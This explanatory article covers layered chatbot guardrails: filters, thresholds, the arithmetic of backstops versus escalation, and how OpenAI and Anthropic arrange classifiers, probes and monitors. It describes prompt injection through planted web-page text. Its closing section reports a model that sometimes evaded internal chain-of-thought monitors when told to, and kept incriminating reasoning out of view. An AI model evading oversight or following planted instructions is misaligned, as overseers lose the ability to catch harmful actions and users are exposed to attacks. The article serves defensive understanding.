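# First-line and second-line guardrails in chatbots, and why attacks on the pipeline need their own threat model

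## What stands between a user's message and a chatbot's reply?

A chatbot is a service that uses a language model to answer written messages in ordinary language. Developers place automatic mechanisms, usually called guardrails, around the model to restrict what the service accepts, produces or does. Some check the user's message before the model answers it, some check the answer, and others limit the actions the model can trigger in other software. The model layer is separate from these guardrails and consists of the model's tendency, learned in training, to decline certain requests or answer them safely.

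Developers combine safeguards because every one of them fails sometimes. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, calls this strategy defence in depth and illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard with holes, and harm gets through where the holes line up. How often they line up depends partly on how the safeguards connect, so it helps to know the order in which a message passes through them.

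### The model and its training

Text enters and leaves a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates the probability of each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The calculation uses the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit the training text.

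After this first stage of training, a model only continues text, harmful or harmless, and may not follow instructions, so developers train it further. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report on practice among the industry body's member AI companies, describes the common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the behaviour they want, including refusals of dangerous requests, and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare different answers to the same question, and further training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. A newer variant replaces most of the human judges with an AI system that applies written principles. The part of this further training that teaches a model to decline requests is called refusal training.

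Safety training works imperfectly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods change how a model responds but leave its underlying capabilities in place, so a request in an unfamiliar form can still get an answer that a plain request would not. Developers can train against each new failure, but too much of this training makes a model decline legitimate questions, for instance about medicine. Bengio and colleagues collected the figures that developers reported for major models of 2024 and 2025, which showed that attackers given ten tries still got past the safeguards about half the time. Developers have since replaced those models, and the success rate was already falling, but a rate near half is too high for these safeguards to be the only protection.

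### Two messages on their way through

*How to use the moderation API*, OpenAI's guide for programmers who build services on its models, gives two example messages to a chatbot. In one, a user would kill for a cup of coffee and asks where to get one nearby. In the other, a user wants to hurt some people and asks how. The coffee message is a good test because it contains a violent word but no violent intent. OpenAI's demonstration has only two filters, while a large service has more stages.

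The first checks are on the user's account. A service may verify the user's identity, decide which features they can use, and watch for odd patterns such as logins from unexpected places. Verified specialists sometimes get a version with fewer restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of medical researchers who need to discuss pathogens for vaccine work. Our two users have ordinary accounts in good standing, so both pass these checks.

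Next is the input filter, a classifier that sorts messages into harmful and harmless. The simplest filters match text against fixed patterns. Others are small models trained for the task, or general language models instructed to judge the text. Many classifiers produce a score, and the service treats an item as harmful once its score reaches a decision threshold that the developer sets. The input filter is a first-line check because it is the first external check on the message. Any check that acts after it is second-line.

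In OpenAI's demonstration, the filter passed the coffee message but blocked the other, and the program returned a stock reply asking the user to rephrase. Most harmful messages this blunt would be stopped here. But filters miss things, so suppose this one missed the harmful message and both messages continue through the pipeline.

The service joins each user message to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions on how the model should treat users. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that the model receives the two as a single piece of text. Both are in ordinary language, and nothing in their format shows which is the developer's and which is the user's. The model has only its training and the wording to tell them apart.

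The model then generates an answer. If refusal training works, the second user gets a polite refusal. In OpenAI's demonstration, the first user got a reply saying that the model had no access to their location and suggesting a map application.

A chatbot with tools could have looked for the café itself. In a tool call, the model writes a request, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text. A wrong output can then do more harm than offensive text, because the software might send an email or run code. Developers therefore confine tools to a closed-off environment with limited network access, or require a person's approval before code runs. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers also make users confirm an agent's whole plan before it acts.

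The model's answer goes to an output filter, which is another classifier with a threshold. If the model complied with the second user's request, this filter is the last automatic check before the text appears on the screen. If the filter flags the answer, the service can block it, alter it, end the session or pass the case to a human reviewer. The service can hold back the whole answer until the filter has checked it, or run the filter while the model is still writing and cut the answer off partway.

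After the chatbot displays its reply, the system logs the conversation. Developers can search these logs for patterns that no check could have found in a single message, and for gaps in the filters. They can also use the logs to act against accounts that have collected many flags. Logging reduces privacy, because the logs also hold the conversations of users who asked harmless questions.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

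A threshold can cause a guardrail to block an answer that should pass. OpenAI's *How to use guardrails*, a companion guide, describes an assistant that may talk about cats and dogs in general but may not recommend breeds. A language model scores every answer from 1, for no breed advice, to 5, for several named breeds, and the program blocks any answer that scores 3 or higher. OpenAI tested it with a request for advice for a new dog owner, chosen because it should pass, but the answer scored 3 and the program blocked it. A threshold of 4 would have let it through, along with every other answer that scored 3, including any that did recommend a breed.

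To choose a threshold, a developer needs to run the filter on test messages already known to be harmful or harmless and count how many of each it blocks. The counts below are invented.

| | Filter flags | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All messages | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 90 out of 288, or about 31%.

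The filter errs on only one harmless message in fifty, but more than two thirds of the messages it flags are harmless, because harmless messages are so much more common. Harmful messages may be even rarer in real traffic. If the same 100 harmful messages were among a million, the filter would flag 90 of them along with 19,998 harmless ones. Its precision would drop below half a per cent, although its recall and false positive rate would be unchanged. To judge a claim that a filter "catches 90%" of harmful messages, a reader therefore also needs its false positive rate and some idea of how common harmful messages are in the traffic.

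Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. OpenAI suggests that a creative writing platform might set a high threshold for some sensitive topics and accept that more doubtful material gets through. In its guardrails guide, the company leans towards a very low threshold for attempts to hijack the model, because a single success can end up all over social media.

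### Why developers put checks outside the model

One reason is that external filters are easier to maintain than the model. Retraining a large model is slow, and any change to its weights can disturb unrelated behaviour. A developer can add a rule to an external filter, change its threshold or train it on recent failures without changing the model. Some safeguards still depend on the model, however. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the intermediate results of its calculation) instead of its text. Probes take little compute to run and are quick to retrain, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model.

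An external check can also examine the finished answer. An input filter has only the question, so it has to predict whether the answer will be harmful. OpenAI's moderation guide gives the example of a request to describe a scene from a violent film in detail. The input filter passed the request, but the output filter blocked the description. That decision was based on the text the user would have read, though whether a film scene should be blocked is debatable.

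The third reason is that an external check may catch attacks that the model misses, though the evidence for this is less reassuring. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey and test of guardrails against attacks on chatbots, that an attack succeeds only if the guardrail lets it pass and the model also produces the harmful answer. A filter therefore adds nothing if it catches only what the model would have refused anyway.

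Their measurements show how large that overlap can be. Across nine types of attack, an average of 23.7% succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Adding a version of Meta's Llama Guard classifier as an input filter lowered the success rate only to 22.7%, although the filter flagged about 30% of the attacks. WildGuard, another open classifier, flagged about 65% and lowered the rate to 14.3%. Most of the attacks Llama Guard caught would probably have failed without it. These percentages are a poor guide to today's commercial services, which use far larger models and newer filters. But for those services too, a filter's recall alone does not show how much protection it adds to a particular model.

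One reason to expect such overlap, according to OpenAI, is that a language model used as a guardrail has the same weaknesses as the model it guards, so one attack may get past both. The company advises adding fixed rules or older kinds of machine learning, which have different weaknesses.

### What the checks cost

Delay is the drawback that users notice first. Wang and colleagues measured it as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it. Most guardrails they tested added about half a second or less. One of the slow ones wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and it was also among the best at stopping attacks. The same classifier took longer as an output filter than as an input filter because it had to wait for the model to finish.

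Developers can hide some of the delay by running the input filter and the model at the same time and discarding the answer if the filter flags the message. This wastes computing whenever an answer is discarded, as in OpenAI's demonstration, where the model had already written its reply to the user who wanted to hurt people. Even without that waste, the computing bill grows with every message a filter examines. Smaller filters cost less to run but tend to be less accurate, which is a large part of why a service might use a small filter on all traffic and a more accurate one on some of it.

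Guardrails also block some harmless requests. The highest false positive rate that Wang and colleagues found was 22.1%, on a set of harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful. On ordinary instructions, the highest rate was 8.3%. The second figure is closer to daily use, and a guardrail with that rate would still block about one harmless request in twelve.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

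A user who wants to hurt people may keep trying after the chatbot refuses. A jailbreak is an attack in which the user tries to get output that the developer has forbidden.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. For example, a user might ask the chatbot to summarise a café's web page where the owner has planted text telling AI models to do something the user never asked for. The chatbot fetches the page through a tool call, the planted text joins the rest of the model's input, and the model may follow it as an instruction, making the user the victim of the attack.

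Sources use the term "prompt injection" differently. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined it, complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an injection requires an application to join untrusted text to a trusted prompt, while a jailbreak attacks the safety filters built into the model. A user can therefore also carry out an injection, by typing text that overrides the system prompt. Real Python, a site for programmers, calls this direct injection and calls the planted web page indirect injection. It adds that OWASP, a software security organisation, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its list of risks. Bengio and colleagues likewise use "prompt injection" for any input designed to get round safeguards, so their figure of a 50% success rate given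 ten attempts covers jailbreaks.

Which checks a service needs depends a good deal on who the attacker is. If a user innocently asks for a summary and the hostile text arrives later through a tool, an input filter that examines only the user's message will miss the attack. Refusing the request or suspending the user's account would punish the wrong person. To stop injections, a service has to examine what its tools return and limit what the model can do after reading it.

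## What makes a check first-line or second-line?

The terms "first-line" and "second-line" have no standard definition for chatbots. Wang and colleagues note that research on guardrails lacks a shared classification, and authors use the phrase "first line of defence" in at least three ways.

### Three meanings of "first line"

Some researchers define first-line checks by their position in the pipeline. Wang and colleagues use the term for guardrails that examine the user's message before it reaches the model. Blocking a harmful message there also saves the computing the model would have used to process it. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to a wider group of defences that act on the prompt, including rewording a message to break up hidden instructions and adding safety rules to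 the system prompt. An output filter cannot be first-line by position, even if it is the service's only filter.

Other researchers use "first-line" to mean a check that needs little compute, screens all traffic and sends suspicious items to a slower, more accurate check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes probes as a first line of defence for a language model classifier that needs more compute. In this sense of the term, a check's position in the pipeline matters less, since a first-line check can examine answers as well as questions.

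The phrase can also refer to the model's own training, with every outside check as the second line. Kramár and colleagues also use it this way in the same review of earlier work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) makes a similar division for a model with advanced hacking abilities. The company wanted a very high standard of training against unauthorised actions by the model, and it described the systems that detect and contain such actions as "a second layer of defense".

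These meanings can conflict. Suppose a small output filter screens every answer and sends the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The filter is first-line if the term means a screen that uses little compute. It is second-line if the term refers to position, because the filter runs after the model, or if the model's training counts as the first line.

As before, whether a check is first-line or second-line depends only on the order in which the external checks act. Anyone who knows that order can classify a check without knowing what it costs or how accurate it is. We treat the model layer separately because counting it as the first line would make every filter second-line, and we could no longer use the terms to distinguish between filters.

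### Backstops and escalation

The order of two checks doesn't determine how the service uses their verdicts. That use matters more than the order, and the label "second-line" obscures it.

A second-line check examines what the first-line check let through. The service blocks a message if either check flags it, so a harmful message has to get past both. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes such a system, with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output.

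With escalation, the second check examines only what the first one flagged, and the service blocks a message only if both flag it. A flag from the first check only prompts a closer look, and the user may never notice it. But a harmful message that the first check misses gets through, because the second check never receives it. An attacker can therefore get past an escalation by evading either check, whereas getting past a backstop requires evading both.

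Doctors who combine two diagnostic tests face the same choice. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes an "OR" rule, which diagnoses the disease if either test is positive, and an "AND" rule, which requires both. A backstop follows the OR rule, and escalation follows the AND rule. The review also warns that a poor first test undermines the whole sequence, however good the second is, because patients it wrongly clears never get the second test.

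### The arithmetic of two checks

Let r1 and r2 be the recalls of the first and second checks, and f1 and f2 their false positive rates. Assume for now that the checks' errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, medical researchers often assume this because it simplifies the math and manufacturers rarely report how much their tests depend on each other.

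With a backstop, a harmful message gets through only if both checks miss it. The first check misses a share 1 − r1 of harmful messages, and the second misses a share 1 − r2 of those. The share that gets through is therefore (1 − r1)(1 − r2), and the backstop catches the rest:

Recall with a backstop = 1 − (1 − r1)(1 − r2)

A harmless message also has to pass both checks. The first passes a share 1 − f1 of harmless messages, and the second passes a share 1 − f2 of those. The service wrongly blocks whatever is left:

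False positive rate with a backstop = 1 − (1 − f1)(1 − f2)

With escalation, the first check has to flag a message before the second can examine it. The first flags a share r1 of harmful messages, and the second confirms a share r2 of those. The same reasoning applies to harmless messages:

Recall with escalation = r1 × r2

False positive rate with escalation = f1 × f2

When both false positive rates are small, the overall rate is close to f1 + f2 with a backstop and roughly f1 × f2 with escalation, which is much smaller.

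In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million messages, of which 100 are harmful. Its first check has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Its second has 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate.

With a backstop, the first check catches 95 of the harmful messages, and the second catches four of the five that the first misses, for a total of 99. The first check also blocks about 50,000 harmless messages. The second blocks a tenth of the remaining 950,000 or so, which brings the total of harmless messages blocked to about 145,000.

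With escalation, the first check flags the same 95 harmful and 50,000 harmless messages, but the service doesn't block any of them yet. The second check confirms the flags on 76 of the harmful messages (80%) and about 5,000 of the harmless ones (10%).

| Arrangement | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked | Messages the second check examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 95 | 50,000 | none |
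| Second check alone | 80 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Backstop | 99 | 145,000 | 950,000 |
| Escalation | 76 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

*Time for a diagnostic sea-change* (Gass, 2020), an article on testing for tropical diseases, combines two tests with the same recalls and gets the same 99% and 76%.

Swapping the two checks would change the workload but not the number of catches or wrongful blocks, because the formulas for those give the same result in either order. If the check with the 10% false positive rate came first in the escalation, the other would examine about 100,000 messages instead of 50,000.

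### Why rare harm favours escalation

Compared with the first check alone, the backstop catches four more harmful messages but blocks about 95,000 more harmless ones, or nearly 24,000 for each extra catch. Escalation misses 19 more harmful messages than the first check alone and blocks about 45,000 fewer harmless ones, or roughly 2,400 fewer for each extra miss. A service might accept the backstop's extra wrongful blocks if a single miss could help someone build a weapon, but it probably wouldn't accept them to stop a few more insults.

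The backstop wrongly blocks so many harmless messages for each extra harmful one it catches because harmful messages are rare. If half of the million messages were harmful, the same backstop would catch 115,000 more harmful messages than escalation and wrongly block only 70,000 more harmless ones. Most developers would then probably choose the backstop, even though the checks would be no better than before.

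Because harmful messages are rare, most flags are also wrong, as they were for the single filter in the earlier example. Only about one in 1,500 of the messages that the backstop blocks is harmful. With escalation, the proportion rises to about one in 67, so more than 98% of the blocked messages are still harmless. Gass reaches the same conclusion about diseases that are close to elimination. When few people are infected, lowering a test's false positive rate makes a positive result much more trustworthy, while raising its recall hardly helps.

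The invented service would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% for half of its blocks to be correct. Few single checks are likely to achieve that without missing many attacks. Two independent checks with false positive rates of 1% each would reach it through escalation, where a message is blocked only if both flag it. If the second check were instead a backstop, so that either could block a message, the pair would wrongly block about 2% of harmless messages.

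Developers can build this preference into how they choose thresholds. Kramár and colleagues tuned their probes, which look for requests to help with cyberattacks, by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. Compared with missed attacks, false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much, while false alarms on legitimate security questions, which resemble attacks, counted less than half as much. The researchers wanted almost never to flag an ordinary user but could accept flagging the occasional security expert.

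The ten-to-one weighting clearly favours escalation for the invented service. Ten times the false positive rate plus the share of attacks missed comes to 146 percentage points for the backstop, 55 for the first check alone and 29 for escalation. But the weighting is a judgement about harm, and a developer who worried more about missed attacks could choose different weights and reach the opposite answer.

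### What escalation costs

The other reason large services favour escalation is that it uses less compute. If the first check uses c1 units of compute per message, the second uses c2, and the service escalates a share e of its traffic, the average compute per message is c1 + e × c2. When the second check is a backstop, it has to examine nearly every message, so e is close to one. Escalation also spares most users the delay of a second check.

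*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic system whose first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and escalated about a tenth of the traffic to it. Running the first classifier on all traffic and the second on that tenth therefore cost about 43% as much as running the second on everything. The first classifier accounted for roughly 77% of the pair's cost, so making it cheaper would have saved more than cutting the second classifier's cost by the same percentage.

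A very expensive second check can cost more in total than the first, even if it handles only a small share of traffic. *Escalate or Close* (2026) examines a similar arrangement for detecting attacks on websites, in which a fast model screens every request and a slower tier investigates some of them. For a site with ten million requests a day, one fast model would cost about 93,000 dollars a year and another about 614,000. If the fast tier escalates 5% of harmless traffic, the slow tier costs more in total than the fast tier once an investigation costs more than 20 fast screenings. With the cheaper model, 20 screenings cost only about a twentieth of a cent. A human reviewer costs far more than that per case, so a service that escalates to people has to keep the escalated share very small.

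### Why the first stage needs high recall

The recall of an escalation cannot exceed that of its first check, because r1 × r2 cannot be larger than r1. If the first check misses 30% of harmful messages, the escalation catches at most 70% of them, even if the second check is perfect. The first check's false alarms do less damage because the second check can still clear them, so developers set the first threshold low. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of the attacks collected in its own tests.

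The invented service's second check was weaker than its first, which showed the effect of the arrangement but would be a poor design. Suppose the service replaces the second check with a slower classifier that has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and lowers the first check's threshold, raising that check's recall to 99% and its false positive rate to 10%. Escalation now catches about 94 of the 100 harmful messages and wrongly blocks about 1,000 harmless ones. Running the slow classifier on every message would catch 95 and wrongly block about 10,000. Escalation therefore misses about one more harmful message, but it avoids about nine tenths of the wrongful blocks and runs the slow classifier on only about a tenth as many messages.

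This only works if a lightweight check can reach high recall without flagging most of the traffic, and some cannot. *WebOverlay* (2026) reports a failed attempt in another field, detecting pop-ups that cover web pages. On 2,364 pages, a lightweight detector had to discard about a third of the real pop-ups to halve the heavier detector's work. The paper recommends running the heavier detector on every page where a missed pop-up would spoil later work, and using the lightweight one only when there is too much traffic.

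*Escalate or Close* found a similar weakness when it put a screen that needed even less compute in front of the fast model and forwarded only the most suspicious fifth of requests. For one kind of attack absent from the screens' training data, the fast model alone escalated 99% of cases. Adding a simple screen based on short sequences of text cut this to 19%, and using a small language model as the screen cut it to 79%. With fixed rules as the screen, the pipeline escalated 97% of these attacks, but only 29% of attacks that bypass a login. The rules gave most of the login attacks a suspicion score of zero, the same as most harmless requests, so adjusting the threshold could not separate them.

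### Two thresholds, and two cascades

A service can recover some of the lost recall by giving the first check two thresholds. The check blocks messages that score above the upper threshold, passes those that score below the lower one, and escalates the rest. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a medical version, called "believe the extreme", in which only patients with an unclear first result take the second test.

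The first check in the original pair could also block messages outright when its score is high enough. If it blocks 60 of the 100 harmful messages this way, escalates 35 and misses five, the second check catches 80% of the 35, or 28, which brings the total to 88. If the first check also blocks 0.1% of harmless messages outright and escalates 4.9%, the service wrongly blocks about 5,900 of them. With escalation alone, the pair caught 76 harmful messages and wrongly blocked 5,000 harmless ones. The gain depends on whether the first check's highest scores are reliable.

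Kramár and colleagues tested this design with a probe as the first check and a language model as the second. The combination had a lower weighted error than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. They warn, however, that most of the differences between arrangements are unreliable because the uncertainty was large. The pair may have done better than the stronger check alone because each corrected some of the other's mistakes.

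Services can also combine escalation with a backstop. For example, a service could run one pair of checks with escalation on the user's message and another on the model's answer, and block the exchange if either pair confirms a problem. If each pair catches 94% of harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones, the backstop formula gives a combined recall of 99.6% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. Those figures are better than either arrangement achieved in the earlier example, but they again assume independent errors.

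### When checks make the same mistakes

Real checks often fail on the same messages. Gass notes that two medical tests are likely to depend on each other if they measure a similar biological process, such as the production of antibodies. Two filters trained on similar examples may share blind spots for a similar reason. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes how, when two tests are dependent, the second detects a larger share of the cases that the first found and a smaller share of those that the first missed.

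Statisticians correct for this by adding a covariance, which measures how much more often the checks agree than independent checks would. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives the formulas. Write c for the covariance on harmful messages:

Recall with a backstop = 1 − [(1 − r1)(1 − r2) + c]

Recall with escalation = r1 × r2 + c

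The false positive rates change in the same way, with f1 and f2 in place of the recalls and a separate covariance, d, for harmless messages. The share of harmful messages that both checks flag cannot exceed the share that the less sensitive check flags, so c cannot exceed the smaller recall minus r1 × r2. In the original example, that limit is 0.80 − 0.76, or 0.04. Similarly, the limit for d is 0.05 − 0.005, or 0.045.

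| | Independent errors | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Backstop: harmful messages caught | 99 | 95 |
| Backstop: harmless messages blocked | 145,000 | 100,000 |
| Escalation: harmful messages caught | 76 | 80 |
| Escalation: harmless messages blocked | 5,000 | 50,000 |

When the two checks overlap as much as possible, the second flags no harmful message that the first missed. The backstop then catches 95 harmful messages, the same number as the first check alone, so the second check only adds wrongful blocks. Escalation catches slightly more harmful messages than it does with less overlap, because the second check rejects fewer of the first check's correct flags.

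With escalation, maximum covariance means the second check also flags every harmless message that the first check wrongly flags, so wrongful blocks rise tenfold. Even a tenth of that covariance would nearly double them, to about 9,500. For example, if both checks react to the word "kill", they will both flag the message from the user who would kill for a cup of coffee, and escalating it doesn't prevent the block.

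These figures support OpenAI's advice to combine checks with different weaknesses. A probe and a text classifier may make a good pair, because the probe reads the model's activations rather than text. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that checks gave to a collection of jailbreak attempts, a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than two text classifiers did, although all were trained on similar data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two classifiers. However, the comparison of scores covered only jailbreak attempts, and escalation depends most on how often two checks wrongly flag the same harmless message.

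The medical formulas also assume a fixed mix of cases, whereas an attacker can keep changing a message until it gets through. In the original example with independent errors, a harmful message has a 24% chance of getting past the escalation and a 1% chance of getting past the backstop. If each new version had the same chance as the last, an attacker would have a 56% chance of getting at least one past the escalation in three tries, and a 63% chance of getting at least one past the backstop in 100. The model might still refuse to answer, and the service might suspend the account first. But an attacker who learns from each failure could need fewer tries than this.

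## How do deployed chatbots arrange their checks?

OpenAI and Anthropic have described the order of some of their checks and what happens after a check flags something. Both companies screen all traffic to certain models with a fast first-line check and send some of it to a slower second-line check. Their most detailed accounts concern weapons and cyberattacks, where a single failure could do great harm, so these accounts are a poor guide to how the same services handle insults or fraud.

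### OpenAI's two tiers for biology

OpenAI built one such pair of checks for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but assumed it could as a precaution. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's public report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes how the pair works.

A fast classifier first decides whether a piece of text is about biology, without judging whether it is harmful. If the topic is biology, the system passes the text to a monitor. The monitor is a reasoning model, meaning a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It sorts the chatbot's response into a taxonomy of biological threats, and the category determines whether the user may see it. The taxonomy has three main categories:

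- Biological weaponization covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- High-risk dual use covers practical help with making, altering or using a self-replicating agent, even if the user may be working on a vaccine.
- Low-risk dual use covers general explanations that would not enable anyone to run an experiment.

The topical classifier is a first-line check. The monitor is a second-line escalation, because it receives only what the classifier flagged.

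If a student asks how a vaccine prepares the immune system, the classifier flags the question because it is about biology, the monitor rates the answer low-risk, and the student notices nothing. The message from the user who would kill for a cup of coffee never reaches the monitor, and the message from the user who wants to hurt people reaches it only if it mentions something biological. Otherwise, that message is left to the model's training and any other filters the service runs.

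Flagging messages by topic rather than by harm helps the first check reach the high recall that escalation needs, because a small classifier can probably recognise biology more reliably than a disguised request for a weapon. But it also sends every harmless biology question to the slower model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Anthropic's first check instead detects attempts to get past the safeguards, so it doesn't have to escalate most ordinary science questions.

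In each turn of a conversation, OpenAI's pair of models scans the user's message, the chatbot's calls to external tools and the final answer. The later scans can catch what the earlier ones missed, but the same two models run every scan. If the classifier fails to recognise the topic of a strangely worded question, it may also fail on an answer in the same style.

OpenAI applies both checks to all traffic on two GPT-5 reasoning models. It does not list GPT-5's faster model, which answers most questions, among the models covered.

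One of GPT-5's protections against prompt injection works without a classifier or anything else recognising the attack. After the model has used a connector, which gives it access to a source such as the user's email, OpenAI lets it browse only stored copies of web pages. The model might still follow planted text telling it to send private data to a website, but its browser no longer has a live connection to send the data through.

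### Withholding and interrupting answers

Many people use GPT-5 through other companies' services, which are built on OpenAI's API. A developer can attach an identifier to each request so that OpenAI can tell the service's users apart. If OpenAI detects malicious use by a user, it may withhold the model's answers to that user until a monitor has cleared them. In other cases, it may run the monitor while the model is writing and interrupt the answer if the monitor detects harmful content.

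Withholding an answer until the monitor finishes makes the user wait, but it keeps any text the monitor would block from appearing. Interrupting an answer while it is being displayed lets users start reading sooner, but they may see part of a harmful answer before it stops. Withholding answers until they are checked only for previously flagged users therefore limits the delay to a small group who are more likely to ask for something harmful.

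The identifier also lets OpenAI reject requests from one person. Without it, a flag points to the developer's account, and suspending that account would cut off every user of the service. OpenAI recommends the identifier to developers whose traffic repeatedly includes requests for harmful biological information, and it may revoke their access if they decline. Under agreements with some business customers, OpenAI doesn't keep the model's answers, but it still screens them for biological and chemical risk and can act on what it detects.

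Account-level enforcement can also catch what the live checks missed. OpenAI uses automated systems and human experts on biological threats to scan conversations with its reasoning models, and it bans users who try to create such a threat. It tries to stop them from returning under new accounts and may notify the police in extreme cases. This enforcement is slow and can't take back an answer, but OpenAI expects serious misuse to need many answers over weeks or months.

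### Adding probes in GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards on Sol, Terra and Luna, three models the company released in July 2026. The topical classifier now detects content about cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. The monitor has a threat taxonomy for each area and blocks responses in the high-risk categories.

Sol and Terra, the two more capable models, also have probes, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers. Some of these probes help identify the topic, alongside a topical classifier like the one in earlier releases. The system escalates a conversation if either kind of check flags it, so the first tier follows the OR rule internally. A block still requires the monitor to confirm the flag.

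OpenAI uses probes in a second way for what it calls higher-risk use cases. While the model is writing, a first-line probe monitors its activations for patterns that suggest harmful content is about to follow. If the probe detects them, the system pauses the text on the user's screen and escalates to a separate second-line check, which examines the content. The system then blocks the rest of the answer or lets it continue.

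Pausing is a compromise between withholding and interrupting. The probe rarely pauses an answer, so most users get theirs without delay. When it does, the user sees no more text until the second check has finished. Text that appeared before the pause stays visible, so the probe has to react early. As with other probes, OpenAI has to train a separate one for each model.

According to OpenAI, Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. The figure doesn't show how much of that activity was harmful, and the company acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder legitimate users. Users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers.

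OpenAI also tries to keep its safeguards from failing on the same requests. It trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers and from the systems that later review conversations. Separate training should make shared failures less likely, but it can't rule them out, since a request that is hard for one system to recognise may be hard for all of them.

### Different checks for different accounts

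With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a user's history affects more of the pipeline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trained the model with an additional, stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. The stricter boundary rules out most cybersecurity requests that have both defensive and offensive uses, including many that the standard boundary allows. Evidence from the external checks can therefore change how the model layer behaves.

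For the same accounts, the monitoring systems examine a wider context. A check that reads a single conversation may miss a plan that a user has spread over several, because each step can look harmless on its own. OpenAI presented this as an improvement in how its safeguards connect separate conversations. Examining more context requires more computing and more access to what users have written, which are both reasons to limit it to accounts that have already raised concern.

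An account that reaches a risk threshold may first go through a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. Depending on the result, OpenAI may monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for verified access, remove advanced biology or cyber features, or suspend or ban the account. Because legitimate security work can look like an attack, the less severe options let the company respond to suspicious activity without shutting out someone who may have a good reason for it.

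Providers can loosen a chatbot's checks considerably for verified users. OpenAI tested Astra on requests to write code demonstrating that a software flaw is exploitable. Defenders use such code to decide which flaws to repair first. The model completed 2.4% of these tasks with the ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the settings for verified defenders. The verified settings still have limits, and the model fully completed only 3.5% of requests on a separate test covering a much wider range of cyber requests.

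Some new models use an older arrangement. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released later in September, use the safeguards from their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

### A monitor that can stop a task

The checks described so far are mainly meant to stop users from misusing the model. For Astra, OpenAI added a monitor for misalignment, which here means the model acting outside the user's instructions, for example by deleting files nobody asked it to delete or sending private data somewhere without permission.

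The monitor reads the conversation, the model's actions and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before answering or acting. If the monitor detects a serious problem, it can automatically pause or end the conversation. It is a second-line guardrail because it examines tasks that the misuse checks have let through. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it covers all tool use by the released version of Astra and requires significant computing power.

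What happens after a pause depends on the product. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may be able to review what the model did and decide whether it should continue. Monitoring stays on if they resume. In the API, the task stops. Business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams.

The monitor's coverage of the API also has gaps. OpenAI doesn't run the monitor on Chat Completions, an older interface, because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. On the newer Responses interface, some requests have no lasting identifier linking them to earlier ones. The monitor can examine each of these requests and send an alert, but it can't follow the whole task or pause it automatically.

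Because the monitor runs alongside the task, a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. This delay matters more for actions than for text, because an answer cut off halfway may be too incomplete to use, but stopping a task doesn't undo an email the model has already sent. Holding every action until the monitor approved it would close this gap, but it would also slow down all the harmless tasks. Asking the user to confirm irreversible actions beforehand offers protection that this monitor doesn't.

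The monitor also depends on the chain of thought being informative, so it becomes less useful as models get better at controlling what they write there. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. These were adversarial tests, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

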